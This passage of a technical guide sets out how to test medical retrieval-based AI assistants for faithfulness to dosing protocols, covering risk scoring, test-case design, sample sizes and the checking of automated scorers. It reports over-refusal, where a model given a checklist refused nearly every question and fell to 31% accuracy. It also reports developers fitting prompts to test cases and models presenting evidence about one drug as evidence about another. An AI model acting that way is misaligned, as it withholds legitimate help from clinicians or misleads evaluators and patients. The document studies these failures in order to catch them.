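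Severity alone does not show which errors to tackle first, because a serious error may be very rare. Under ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices (ISO, *Medical devices*, 2019), manufacturers combine the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm. *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* (van Vroonhoven, 2022) explains that a manufacturer can plot the two on a chart, with probability running from "improbable" to "frequent" and severity from "minor" to "fatal". Each square is marked negligible, in need of further reduction if possible, or unacceptable. Some teams number the levels and multiply them, so that severity 4 and probability 2 score 8.

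The probability of harm can be split in two:

P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that this situation leads to harm. Here, the hazardous situation is a wrong maximum on the nurse's screen. If the assistant gives 4 g in 1 of every 1,000 answers about Drug A, and 1 in 100 of those wrong answers leads to harm, then P, the product of the two, is 1 in 100,000. P2 is below 1 because staff catch some of the mistakes and many patients tolerate the extra gram. If staff across a health service ask the question 500,000 times a year, about five patients a year are harmed.

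A faithfulness test measures only P1. P2 depends on the drug, the patient and the people who read the answer. A team that sets P2 low because "a clinician always checks" needs evidence that clinicians catch such errors. Participants in an MHRA workshop complained that current risk frameworks don't account for how well users can detect a hallucination. They considered ISO 14971 a useful base that needs extra guidance for AI.

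van Vroonhoven adds two warnings. A manufacturer has to consider the milder harms as well as the worst one, because a milder harm may be so much more likely that it carries the greater risk. An extra gram of Drug A might give many patients nausea and a few patients liver failure, and these count as separate risks. The chart also does not decide by itself what is acceptable, since the criteria have to take regulations and other standards into account.

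CREOLA has its own version of this method, with five levels of harm and five of likelihood. The word "major" has a second meaning on the harm scale, where it includes the death of one patient. Only harm to several patients can be "catastrophic".

The likelihood bands are too coarse for dose errors. The framework describes "very low" as a negligible or nearly negligible possibility, but the band covers anything below 1%. An assistant that answers 1,000 dose questions a day with an error rate of 0.9% gives nine wrong doses a day. The bands also refer to sets of 25 examples, where a single error is 4%, so a product can reach "very low" only by making no errors. Zero errors in 25 examples is weak evidence, as the arithmetic at the end of this section shows.

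### The kinds of test case

A set of ordinary questions will produce an error rate but little information about what caused the errors. Each case in the next table isolates one cause. Unless otherwise noted, the patient is a 70 kg adult and the maximum dose the model learned in training is 4 g.

| Kind of case | Example from the protocol | Correct answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
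| Correct passage supplied directly | The tester pastes in the protocol and asks for Drug A's daily maximum | 3 g | The model misread or overrode the text; the search is not to blame |
| Altered number | The same question, with the limit edited to 2.4 g | 2.4 g | "4 g" points to memory |
| Old and new guidance | Last year's protocol has 4 g, this year's has 3 g, and the question asks for the current limit | 3 g, from this year's edition | The search or the model preferred the old edition |
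| National and international guidance | An international guideline has 4 g, and the question asks for the hospital's limit | 3 g | The model ignored which guidance applies |
| Question the document cannot answer | "What does the protocol allow in kidney disease?" | The protocol does not cover it | The model filled the gap from memory |
| Reworded question | "What's the most Drug A he can have in 24 hours?" | 3 g | The result depends on the wording |
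| Near-identical drugs | Drugs A and B have similar names, and the question is about B | 1 g | Misattribution |
| Missing unit | A table reads "Drug A, daily maximum: 3" | The text gives no unit | The model guessed the unit |
| Matched patients | The same question for patients of 48 kg and 52 kg | 2 g, then 3 g | The model ignored the patient's weight |

Supplying the passage directly is most useful when the tester also asks the same question through the full product. If the assistant answers 4 g through its own search but 3 g with the protocol pasted in, the search missed the right passage or surrounded it with distracting ones. If it answers 4 g both times, a better search will not help. *FIDES* (2026), a study of conflicts between retrieved text and memory, fixes the passage for the same reason. Some products do not let testers bypass the search, in which case the supplier has to provide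 a log of the retrieved passages.

Altered-number cases take the most care to build. The steps are:

1. Ask the model for the maximum several times without the protocol. If it nearly always gives the same number, here 4 g, the question is suitable.
2. Choose a new number that differs from both the real limit and the remembered one. The training data might contain 3 g as well as 4 g, but an answer of 2.4 g almost certainly came from the document.
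3. Change every line that depends on the number. Three doses of 1 g would break a limit of 2.4 g, so "1 g every 8 hours" becomes "800 mg every 8 hours".
4. Leave everything else alone, and put the same question to the original protocol as a control.

Without the control, a tester cannot tell whether a model got a question wrong because it overrode the document or because the question was hard. If the model gets 98% of the original cases right and 90% of the altered ones, the conflict explains the 8-point difference. Farrow and colleagues also make only one change per case, although they plant errors in answers rather than in documents. A program checks that each edit stays within set limits, and a model checks that the intended error is present. The team retries failed cases once and discards those that fail again.

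The size of the change matters too, since models in *ClashEval* rejected extreme doses more often than mild ones. A test of local protocols needs mostly mild changes, such as the 2.4 g limit, which is 0.8 times the original, because hospitals rarely set a limit at a tenth of the usual one. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) used trial reports in which a toxic substance replaced the treatment. Deliberately false documents like these raise the separate question of when a model should refuse to follow its source. Whoever edits a protocol for a test also needs to keep the edited copy out of the live document library.

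Like the 3 g protocol, the US label of Tylenol Extra Strength, a brand of paracetamol, limits adults to 3,000 mg a day, below the general maximum of 4,000 mg. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) built 230 questions on paracetamol and ibuprofen around such labels. GPT-4o-mini approved 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day because it checked only the 4,000 mg total and overlooked the 1,000 mg limit for a single dose. This error is another reason to write separate cases for the dose, the frequency and the daily maximum.

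Pairs of editions let a tester use two real texts instead of inventing one. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, built cases this way from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors, pairing old editions with new ones and American editions with international ones. Only 140 of the 283 American topics revised between their two snapshots contained substantive clinical changes, so a tester should compare the editions before writing questions. The model may have seen both editions in training, so an answer of 3 g could come from memory. These pairs can therefore complement altered-number cases but not replace them.

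A question may be unanswerable because the protocol lacks a necessary fact, as with kidney disease, or because the question itself does, as when a nurse asks for a limit without giving the patient's weight. In the second case, a good answer gives both limits or asks for the weight. These cases are particularly important for systems that work from documents, because a document can make a model answer when it shouldn't. When Kousar and colleagues added a sheet of drug facts to the prompt, all eight models they tested became more accurate overall, but six identified fewer of the questions that lacked necessary information or called for clinical judgement.

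Undecidable questions need to be mixed with plenty of answerable ones, or a system could pass by refusing every question. In the same study, GPT-5.4-mini came close to refusing everything when given a checklist that reminded models to look for missing information. It recognised 95% of the undecidable questions and approved none of the prohibited doses, but its overall accuracy was 31%, slightly worse than answering "yes" every time.

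Testing with matched patients helps catch a model that gives the right answer for the wrong reason. Hou and colleagues point out that a model can pass a fixed question by recalling that a drug is risky, without checking whether the rule applies to this patient. Similarly, an assistant that gives 2 g whenever a patient's weight is stated, whatever that weight is, will be right about the 48 kg patient. The tester should therefore count the pair as one case and pass it only if both answers are right. A third patient of exactly 50 kg shows whether the model distinguishes "under 50 kg" from "50 kg or under".

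Reworded questions should read the way staff write, with abbreviations, typing errors and half-finished sentences. Some should contain a false assumption, such as "Drug A is 4 g max, right?" The correct answer stays the same, and the system should correct the nurse's mistake.

To build a test case with a missing unit, the tester can copy a real fragment from the retrieval log in which a table has lost its heading. When the source gives a unit, the reference answer should accept equivalent amounts, such as "3,000 mg" for "3 g".

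### Records, reference answers and contamination

A hospital can test with its own guidelines because they contain no personal data. Real patient records contain the abbreviations, contradictions and missing units that cause errors, but using them requires permission and the removal of identifying details. Synthetic records avoid the privacy problem and let the tester include rare situations, but they are often written by another language model and tend to be tidier than real records.

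In the MHRA's pilot, Philips used a language model to write synthetic radiology reports modelled on real ones, and two radiologists compared 20 pairs. One of them could not tell the synthetic reports from the real ones. However, the two radiologists' scores for how similar the reports were did not correlate significantly, and their scores for the professionalism of the language in the real reports were negatively correlated (−0.52). The MHRA's report suggests that the sample was too small or that the radiologists needed more training in the scoring. Even synthetic reports that look realistic may not provoke the same errors as real ones.

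A sensible compromise is to use synthetic records for the controlled cases and a smaller set of real ones to check that the system doesn't behave differently on them in any important way. The real set should include records from the hospital that will use the product. Studies rarely do this. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist, cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation in which only two tested their system on data from elsewhere and only one analysed the risk to patients. Half of the studies used data from intensive care.

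Each question then needs a reference answer. A model can draft these, but the drafts need checking. In *ClashEval*, Wu and colleagues used a model to check their model-written dose questions for faults such as ambiguity and wrong units, and discarded about half. For a clinical product, a pharmacist or doctor should write each answer and quote the line of the protocol that supports it. A second person should answer the question independently, using only the document.

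People can agree closely on this task. In Kousar and colleagues' study, two annotators who followed a written guide gave the same label to 222 of 230 questions (97%). The reviewers who judged severity for Farrow and colleagues agreed far less. Where annotators disagree, the document may be ambiguous, and the hospital will want to know that before using it with a model.

The reference answer has to include the conditions as well as the number. *FDARxBench* (2026), a benchmark based on American drug labels, requires an answer to give the same key doses, frequencies and thresholds as the reference, and leaving out a major patient group can make the answer incorrect. By that rule, "3 g a day" is an incomplete answer to "What is the maximum for adults?" because it omits the limit for light patients, though it would be complete if the question were about a man of 70 kg. The tester should decide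 which question to ask and write the reference answer to match.

Test material is contaminated if it was in the model's training data. Public guidelines are almost certainly contaminated, and public benchmarks become so over time. The simplest check is to ask each question once without the document. If the model still answers correctly, the case may be useful for measuring accuracy in daily use, but it does not measure faithfulness. The best protection is to use altered numbers and unpublished local protocols.

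Developers can also contaminate a test without retraining the model, by adjusting their prompt until it does well on the test cases. Asgari and colleagues compared successive prompts on the same small set of mock consultations. This is a fair way to choose between prompts, but the chosen prompt has been partly fitted to those consultations and would probably make errors more often on new ones. A buyer should keep a separate set of cases that the supplier has never seen.

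### Repeated runs

Testing each question once is not enough when an application picks its words partly at random. In the invented example from the previous section, where the right limit has a probability of 0.70, five runs have an 83% chance of producing at least one wrong answer.

How the tester uses the five answers matters just as much. Kousar and colleagues took the most common of the five as the final answer, which is reasonable for comparing models but hides errors that matter for safety. In this example, the most common answer would be correct 84% of the time, although three nurses in ten get a wrong dose. A safety test should count every run and flag any question that has produced even one major error.

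Agreement between runs also does not show that a model is accurate. GPT-5.6-terra, the most consistent of the eight models, matched its own most common answer 94% of the time, but only 55% of its final answers were correct. A model that has memorized a figure of 4 g can give it five times in a row even when it is wrong.

Asgari and colleagues made their runs more repeatable by setting the randomness to zero and fixing the starting point of the random number generator. This helps a developer see the effect of a new prompt. The final test should use the settings the product has in the clinic.

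### How many cases are enough

A clean test result is less reassuring than it looks. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance that all n of them come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

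p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a tester needs about 3,000 cases with no errors to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000.

| Clean cases | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row shows a problem with CREOLA's likelihood bands. A result of no errors in 25 examples is in the "very low" band, but it is compatible with an error rate of 11%, which is in the "medium" band.

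If the test finds one error, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 4,700 cases to show that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. A developer also can't count on an error-free test just because the product is better than the target. A system with a true error rate of 1 in 3,000, a third of the target rate, has only a 37% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error. To have a 90% chance, its true rate must be about 1 in 30,000.

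The rule applies only to the kind of question in the test. Conflict cases are deliberately hard, so the error rate on them does not predict the rate in daily use. To estimate that rate, the tester needs a random sample of questions that staff have asked. The rule also applies separately to each group of cases. If the model makes no errors on 3,000 cases, but only 50 of them are about near-identical drugs, the upper bound on the error rate for that group is still 6%.

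Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose that the 3,000 cases consist of ten questions on each of 300 drugs. If the model has a firm but wrong memory of one drug, it may fail all ten of its questions, and if it reads one page correctly, it may pass all ten. The later questions then add little. A standard correction gives the number of independent cases that the set is worth:

effective cases = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

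Here m is the number of cases in each group, and ρ is how strongly results within a group are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

| ρ | Effective cases | Upper bound if all 3,000 are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,579 | about 1 in 530 |
| 0.5 | 545 | about 1 in 180 |
| 1 | 300 | 1 in 100 |

A test without errors cannot be used to estimate ρ, because there are no failures to cluster. The cautious approach is to assume the highest possible ρ and count drugs or documents rather than questions. Repeated runs and rewordings of the same question do not count as new cases, so 600 questions asked five times each are at most 600 independent cases.

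Even items about different drugs may share the same dose value. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* used 1,848 items with only 449 distinct dose values, so it kept all the items for each drug together when dividing the data into training and test sets.

When a test produces errors, the tester can estimate from the data how much they cluster. Kousar and colleagues calculated their error margins by drawing 2,000 random samples of questions, keeping each question's five answers together. Bergamaschi and colleagues did the same with their clinical scenarios. If several questions share a drug, the tester should keep all of that drug's questions together. The method fails when the test produces no errors, because every random sample then has no errors either and the margin comes out as zero. In that case the tester has to go back to 3/n, where n is the number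 of drugs.

Few hospitals have 3,000 separate protocols. A hospital with 300 can test every dose and threshold in all of them, so no document is left untested. It still has to sample the ways staff might ask about them.

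## Scoring answers against the source and checking the scorer

After the test run, a person or a program has to compare every answer with its source document. The usual standard is for a clinician to do this with the document open. Software is faster and cheaper, but it also makes mistakes. If the system under test is wrong once in a hundred answers and the scorer is wrong five times in a hundred, most of the reported errors will be correct answers that the scorer misjudged.

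### Clinician review

A reviewer looks for each statement of the answer in the source and marks it as supported, contradicted or absent. The reviewer then rereads the source for needed facts that the answer left out. The source has to be open throughout, because a pharmacist who scores from general knowledge will pass "4 g a day", the usual maximum, even if the source gives a different limit.

Simple questions seem to work better than fine scales. In Philips's study for the MHRA's pilot, two radiologists used scales from 0 to 10 to score 70 short conclusions drawn from radiology reports. Their agreement was only fair, and the pilot report suggests using three or five levels instead. Farrow and colleagues highlighted each planted error and asked clinicians for a yes or no on whether it could change a patient's care. Both reviewers said yes for all nine dosage errors and all nine threshold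 errors, but they disagreed on seven of the nine pieces of invented evidence.

Clinicians readily agree that a wrong dose matters once someone has pointed it out. Because the errors were highlighted, the exercise did not test whether clinicians would have noticed them on their own. A test team can find out by planting errors in a few of the answers under review without telling reviewers which ones.

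### Splitting an answer into claims

Most automated methods work like SourceCheckup, splitting an answer into short claims and checking each one. The usual score is a proportion:

faithfulness score = supported claims / all claims

FActScore, a well-known general-purpose method, breaks long texts into "atomic" claims and scores each against a reference collection (*Framework for Grounding Healthcare LLMs in a Causal Knowledge Graph*, 2026). Scoring claims separately is useful because one score for a whole medical answer can hide an isolated mistake that matters clinically (*MedRAGChecker*, 2026).

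Averaging the claims brings the same problem back. Suppose an answer about Drug A makes 20 claims. Nineteen match the protocol, and the other gives the maximum daily dose as 30 g instead of 3 g, a tenfold overdose. The answer scores 19/20, or 0.95, the same as if its only error were a wrong publication date.

High averages over many answers are just as hard to interpret. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) reports an average faithfulness of 0.995 on 70 questions for a RAG system for NICE guidelines built on OpenAI's o4-mini, compared with 0.348 for the same model without retrieval. If each answer contained 20 claims, seven of the 70 answers could each include a wrong dose and the average would still be 0.995.

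Padding also raises the score. An answer with five claims, one of them a wrong dose, scores 0.80. Adding fifteen correct claims copied from the protocol raises the score to 0.95 without correcting the dose.

The program that splits an answer into claims affects the score. When Farrow and colleagues tried a published medical fact-checker called MedScore, it produced 170 claims per answer on average, while their own checker produced 36. At those counts, one wrong claim gives a score of 0.994 with MedScore and 0.972 with their checker. Splitting can also remove a condition. For example, "Patients under 50 kg: maximum 2 g a day" may become "The maximum is 2 g a day", which is wrong for most adults. Each claim needs to keep its drug, patient group and unit.

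A more useful report gives the serious errors their own line. The figures below come from an invented test of 500 answers with 20 claims each:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Supported claims / all claims | 9,940 of 10,000 (0.994) |
| Answers with at least one major error | 10 of 500 (2%) |
| Wrong doses and thresholds / all doses and thresholds | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Contradictions | 12 claims |
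| Unsupported additions | 48 claims |
| Needed facts left out | 30 of 1,500 (2%) |

A buyer should look first at the second row, since it gives the chance that a clinician who opens an answer will find something dangerous in it. If that row is zero, the supplier should report the rule-of-three upper bound beside it. The last row is necessary because the usual formula doesn't count omissions, so an answer of one correct sentence scores 1.0 no matter what it leaves out.

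None of these figures shows whether the model used the document. Gonehal, Wen and Novey, in *The Hallucination Dependence Index*, point out that two models can both have 87% of their claims supported and still differ in clinical safety, because one reads the evidence and the other already produces plausible content from training. They run each model with and without the source, under otherwise identical prompts, and report the fraction of its hallucination that the source removes:

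index = (rate without source − rate with source) / rate without source

Suppose 13% of claims from each of two models are unsupported when the models have the source. Without it, the figure is 65% for the first model and 20% for the second, so the index is 0.80 for the first and 0.35 for the second. The second model may already know the subject well, so its low rate with the source is only weak evidence that it would follow an unusual local protocol, which conflict cases test directly.

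### Entailment models

Once a program has a list of claims, an entailment model can judge each one. This is a classifier that receives two texts and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. If the first text is a source passage and the second is a claim, the three outputs mean that the claim is supported, contradicts the source or is an unsupported addition. These models are often small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers.

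*Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of clinical trial summaries, found that unsupported claims were the main fault and the one that entailment scores were worst at detecting. For example, a summary might add that a treatment was "well tolerated" when the source never mentions side effects. Nothing in the source contradicts the phrase, so a score that mostly responds to conflict barely changes. *Faithful by Design* recommends entailment scores for screening whether a system is getting better or worse, but advises against treating them as calibrated measurements.

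Larger language models can also misjudge what follows from a clinical text. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) tested whether models could tell if a causal conclusion followed from a short clinical statement. This was the easiest kind of inference in the benchmark, but accuracy averaged 49% across models and prompts, and the best combination reached 77%. When the same causal principles appeared as plain true-or-false questions, the models were right at least 95% of the time. Some correct verdicts rested on bad reasoning. A model might reject the claim that a drug caused an improvement because a 40% response rate seemed too low, when the problem was that the study had no comparison group. A dose claim usually needs less inference than a causal claim, but "reduce the dose if clearance falls below 30" still requires some.

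### Model judges

A model judge is more flexible because it can read a long document and a long answer, apply written instructions and explain its verdict. But the Philips study shows that it can easily apply those instructions differently from the clinicians.

Philips used one language model to write conclusions for radiology reports and another to score them from 0 to 10 for accuracy, clarity, groundedness and completeness. Because the judge's scores varied from run to run, the team ran each evaluation ten times and measured the spread. Two radiologists then marked whether they agreed with the judge's scores for the 70 conclusions, which gives 140 ratings for each quality:

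| Quality | Radiologists agreed with the judge |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 117 of 140 (84%) |
| Groundedness | 109 of 140 (78%) |
| Accuracy | 105 of 140 (75%) |
| Completeness | 91 of 140 (65%) |

The MHRA's report attributes part of the disagreement over groundedness to the mismatch in definitions described earlier. The judge tended to count omissions against groundedness and the radiologists did not, so the judge could mark down a short conclusion that was entirely faithful. The judge also gave higher scores to conclusions that included recommendations, even ones the radiologists thought inappropriate, such as advice to operate. It rarely gave anything but high scores, such as 9.

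A judge's prompt should define each kind of error, with examples, and ask about omissions separately. Asking a yes-or-no question about one claim ("Does the protocol give this maximum for this drug and this patient group?") leaves less room for the judge's own interpretation than asking for a score out of ten.

The 78% agreement rate also doesn't show whether the judge passed bad conclusions or failed good ones, and passing bad ones is far more dangerous. Philips prepared suitable material to test this. The team took 20 original and 20 synthetic reports and planted five errors in each, such as swapping left and right, naming another organ or reversing a negation, for a total of 200 altered reports. It also made harmless changes that the judge should ignore. However, the results section gives the radiologists' agreement but no detection rate for the planted errors.

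The MHRA also raises a concern it calls circularity. If similar models write and judge the text, they may share errors, which the judge then reinforces instead of catching. A judge that learned the figure 4 g in training might accept an answer of 4 g unless its prompt includes the protocol and tells it to use nothing else. Choosing a judge from another developer helps, but models from different developers have still learned from much of the same text.

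### What a rubric misses

Many medical benchmarks give the judge a rubric, a checklist of criteria that each add or subtract points. In HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, doctors wrote most of the criteria specifically for the conversation being scored. In September 2026, Farrow and colleagues measured how often rubric scores change when an answer contains a known error.

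The test started with answers written by OpenAI's o3 model. Two models first had to agree that an answer had a natural place for a given type of error, so a dosage error needed an answer that mentioned a dose. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then inserted the error. For dosage and threshold errors, it could remove at most six tokens and add at most six. If the same figure appeared twice, it had to change both so that the answer didn't contradict itself. In one example, it changed an anticoagulant course "to complete 3 months" to 3 weeks, and changed the later patient review from 3 months to 3 weeks as well. The judge then scored the original and altered answers separately with the same rubric.

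The next table gives the percentage of pairs in which the two scores were identical, on HealthBench and two similar benchmarks. The last column is from a second experiment on the HealthBench answers, in which the rubric described the error types. It gives the percentage of planted errors that the matching criterion caught.

| Planted error | Same score: HealthBench | Same score: LiveMedBench | Same score: HealthBench Professional | Caught by a targeted criterion |
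|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little urgency | 24 | 64 | 86 | 44 |
| Wrong treatment | 34 | 57 | 81 | 62 |
| Missed contraindication | 39 | 70 | 74 | 57 |
| Too much urgency | 42 | 67 | 88 | 86 |
| Omission | 56 | 76 | 88 | 2 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 56 | 71 | 83 | 27 |
| Invented evidence | 66 | 83 | 92 | 91 |
| Extra diagnosis | 67 | 86 | 89 | 60 |
| Failure to ask for information | 67 | 70 | 79 | 33 |
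| Wrong dose | 69 | 85 | 93 | 31 |
| Overgeneralisation | 70 | 83 | 90 | 1 |
| Wrong threshold | 72 | 80 | 91 | 17 |
| Overconfidence | 73 | 81 | 94 | 15 |

(The row for failure to ask for information rests on only 6 HealthBench pairs and 14 from HealthBench Professional.)

Clinicians unanimously agreed that the dosage and threshold errors they reviewed could change a patient's care, yet these errors were among the least likely to affect the score. On HealthBench, a wrong dose lowered the score in 20% of pairs and raised it in 12%. Some of the increases are probably noise in the judge. When the team regraded all 1,921 HealthBench pairs on another day with the same settings, 13% moved between "original better", "same" and "altered better".

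The main reason for the misses was that no criterion mentioned the altered fact, which was the case for 72% of the questions with dosage errors and 88% of those with threshold errors. A doctor writing a rubric for a conversation about chest pain will remember to ask whether the answer sends the patient to hospital, but can hardly list every number that a future answer might get wrong. Longer rubrics broke more ties, but about as often in favour of the altered answer as against it.

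Targeted criteria recovered 31% of the dosage errors and 17% of the threshold errors, with false alarms on under 2% of the original answers for both. The 91% for invented evidence overstates the judge's ability to detect fabrication, because the judge had no source to consult and relied on its training. When the researchers replaced 30 of the invented studies with real ones published after 2024, the judge labeled 29 of them fabricated, sometimes on the grounds that the date was in the future. It also rejected 8 of 10 real studies published before 2024.

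Searching for evidence caught errors that the rubric had missed. The researchers took 380 pairs that the rubric had scored equally, split each answer into claims, searched Google for each claim and had GPT-4.1 judge whether the results supported it. This method flagged 30 of 36 wrong doses and 22 of 36 wrong thresholds, but it also flagged the original claim in 20 of the 36 dosage pairs and 19 of the 36 threshold pairs. For thresholds, it flagged planted errors only slightly more often than the text they replaced. Nobody had verified the original answers, so some of the flags on them may have been correct.

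These experiments tested whether answers were true, without a supplied source document. Testing answers against a protocol is easier because the protocol contains every figure that matters, so the rubric can include specific criteria such as "gives the daily maximum for Drug A as 3 g". Another experiment by Farrow and colleagues supports this approach. They compared 490 correct medical answers with subtly false versions, using AUROC, which here is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher, counting ties as half. A result of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the hardest pairs, GPT-4.1 reached 0.79 with detailed rubrics. Without the criteria that named specific facts, it fell to 0.66, and ties rose from 4% to 39%. Detailed rubrics helped weaker judges most. Across all pairs, the small model Qwen3-14B improved from 0.58 with a generic rubric to 0.79 with a detailed one, close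 to GPT-4.1's 0.83.

### Matching numbers and units

Doses and thresholds are the one part of an answer that a program can check by fixed rules, with the same verdict every time. For each number in the answer, the program has to:

1. identify the drug, the patient group, the unit and the kind of quantity (single dose, daily maximum, threshold);
2. convert it to a standard unit, so that "3,000 mg" becomes 3 g;
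3. work out daily totals, so that "1 g every 8 hours" becomes 24/8 × 1 g = 3 g a day;
4. compare the result with the reference answer, including the direction of any comparison.

Such programs usually fail at the first step, since the arithmetic is trivial. A program that only searches for "3 g" will wrongly pass "The maximum is 4 g, although some hospitals use 3 g". One that rejects any mention of 4 g will wrongly fail "3 g, lower than the usual 4 g". Pattern matching on American drug labels, described earlier, confused maintenance doses with maximum doses for the same reason.

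One compromise is to have a language model fill in a form with the drug, group, quantity, number and unit, then use fixed rules for the comparison. A person should review any answer that does not fit the form, because counting it as a pass would let the strangest answers escape checking. Rules also can't assess advice without figures, such as "halve the dose", unless someone has written a rule for that wording.

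### Citations and the wrong drug

A citation check has to establish that the link opens, that the cited passage supports the claim, and that the passage concerns the same drug, disease and patient group. Asking the model where a sentence came from is a poor substitute for this check. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, had two small open models name the source sentences behind their own summaries of radiology reports and consultations. The models' choices scored between 29 and 42 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match with the reference, and random choices scored 27 to 31.

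Small models built for the task can check citations in bulk. *Med-V1* (2026) applied one to clinical guidelines published between 2015 and 2025, checking about 57,000 pairs of a guideline statement and the paper it cited. The researchers then analyzed 100 of the pairs the model had flagged as contradictions. Reviewing flagged pairs reveals false alarms, but finding the contradictions a checker missed also requires reading a sample of the pairs it passed.

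Even a real citation to a passage that contains the claim can mislead. In *Deceptive Grounding*, a preprint from the Korean medical AI company Lunit, Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026) measured how often responses present clinical evidence about one drug as evidence about the drug in the question. They call such responses deceptively grounded. Because every claim comes from a real document, a response with this kind of misattribution can pass every check described so far, with near-perfect faithfulness, no detected hallucinations and genuine citations.

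In the earlier example, the assistant gives Drug B's maximum, 1 g a day, for Drug A. If the splitting step reduces the answer to "The maximum is 1 g a day", an entailment model will find support for it in the protocol.

In a controlled benchmark of 13 models, deceptive grounding rates ranged from 8% to 87% under the most adversarial conditions. Medical training did not protect against it, and rates in medical and biomedical models reached 86.7%. Removing the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents eliminated this kind of error, but the models then made things up instead. A stricter search that excludes documents about other drugs would therefore also need to let the model report that it found nothing.

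Caruzzo and colleagues measured how often deceptive grounding occurs in normal use, which the adversarial rates do not estimate. They examined 740 drug-disease pairs in a RAG system already in service and found deceptive grounding in 7.8% of all pairs and 13.6% of those involving recently approved drugs. New drugs have less published evidence, so a search is probably more likely to return documents about an older, related drug.

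Their remedy is to ask separately whether each piece of cited evidence applies to the drug in the query. Against human labels, this check caught 98.7% of the deceptive cases, and 97.0% of its flags were correct. They report that no existing evaluation framework includes it. A hospital can add it with little extra work by having the judge write down the drug in the question and the drug in the cited passage before deciding whether they match. The same comparison works for diseases and patient groups. *Framework for Grounding Healthcare LLMs in a Causal Knowledge Graph* gets a similar safeguard by storing each causal claim as a subject, a relation and an object, all of which have to match.

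An answer can also be about the right drug and agree with the source, yet still leave a false impression. *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (2025) describes a response that called a rise in undiagnosed diabetes a "significant increase". The source reported a statistically significant rise, from 10.3% to 11.6%, but a lay reader would probably imagine a much larger one. Other responses cited decades-old projections to people who almost certainly wanted current figures. Most such answers will pass claim-by-claim checks, so some clinicians should read whole answers as a user would.

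### Scores from the model's attention

The methods so far examine the finished text. Another approach uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes as the model produces a token. Yan and colleagues built a tool called ClinTrace that turns these weights into a score for every sentence of a summary. For each token the model writes, the tool:

1. averages the attention weights over all layers and attention heads;
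2. adds up the average weights within each sentence of the source;
3. records the largest of these sums as the token's score.

The sentence's score then combines its tokens' scores, for example by taking their mean. A high score means the model's attention was concentrated on one source sentence, while a low score means it was spread thinly, which may indicate that the model made the content up. In one example, the lowest-scoring sentence said the doctor had stressed the need for further investigation, but this did not happen in the consultation.

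The results depended heavily on the model. For HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical model, the AUROC was 0.77, meaning that given one supported and one unsupported sentence, the tool scored the supported one higher 77% of the time. For the general model Qwen3-8B, it was 0.59, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Simply measuring each sentence's similarity to the source did about as well on the medical model (0.76) and better on the general one (0.70).

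The tool can also hold back the lowest-scoring sentences for a clinician to check. With HuatuoGPT, withholding the bottom 20% raised the share of supported sentences among the remaining sentences from 61.7% to 72.6%. By these figures, the withheld sentences included about 43% of those with inadequate support, and the other 57% stayed in the summary without a warning.

Yan and colleagues caution that attention is only correlated with support. A wrong dose could still score high, because a model may concentrate its attention on "maximum 3 g a day" but write "4 g". The study's labels also came from a model judge, Claude Opus 4.6, with a manual check of 100 sentences. The method needs access to the model's internal weights, which commercial services generally don't offer. It could help a clinician decide which sentences to check first, but it is a poor basis for estimating an error rate.

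### Correcting a measured rate for the scorer's errors

A scorer's mistakes distort the measured error rate in a predictable way. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the scorer flags, and specificity is the share of correct answers that it passes. If p is the true error rate, the flagged answers consist of real errors and false alarms:

flagged rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

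Solving for p gives

p = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and it flags 6% of answers. Then p = (0.06 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.75, or about 1.3%. In a test of 3,000 answers, the numbers look like this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 32 | 8 | 40 |
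| Correct answers | 148 | 2,812 | 2,960 |
| Total | 180 | 2,820 | 3,000 |

The judge flagged 180 answers, or 6%, but only 32 of them were wrong. It also passed eight wrong answers. The flagged rate is therefore four and a half times the true error rate of 1.3%. In the same test, a judge that passed every answer would agree with a perfect reviewer on 98.7% of them, so a supplier that reports only agreement has not shown that its judge works.

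To measure sensitivity, the tester plants errors in correct answers, as Philips and Farrow and colleagues did, and counts how many the judge flags. To measure specificity, the tester counts how many answers that clinicians have confirmed as correct the judge leaves unflagged. Both need measuring for each type of error, because a judge that detects invented evidence may still miss most threshold errors. Farrow and colleagues found a 17% detection rate for threshold errors. At that rate, the formula's denominator is only about 0.15, so dividing by it makes any sampling error in the flagged rate almost seven times larger.

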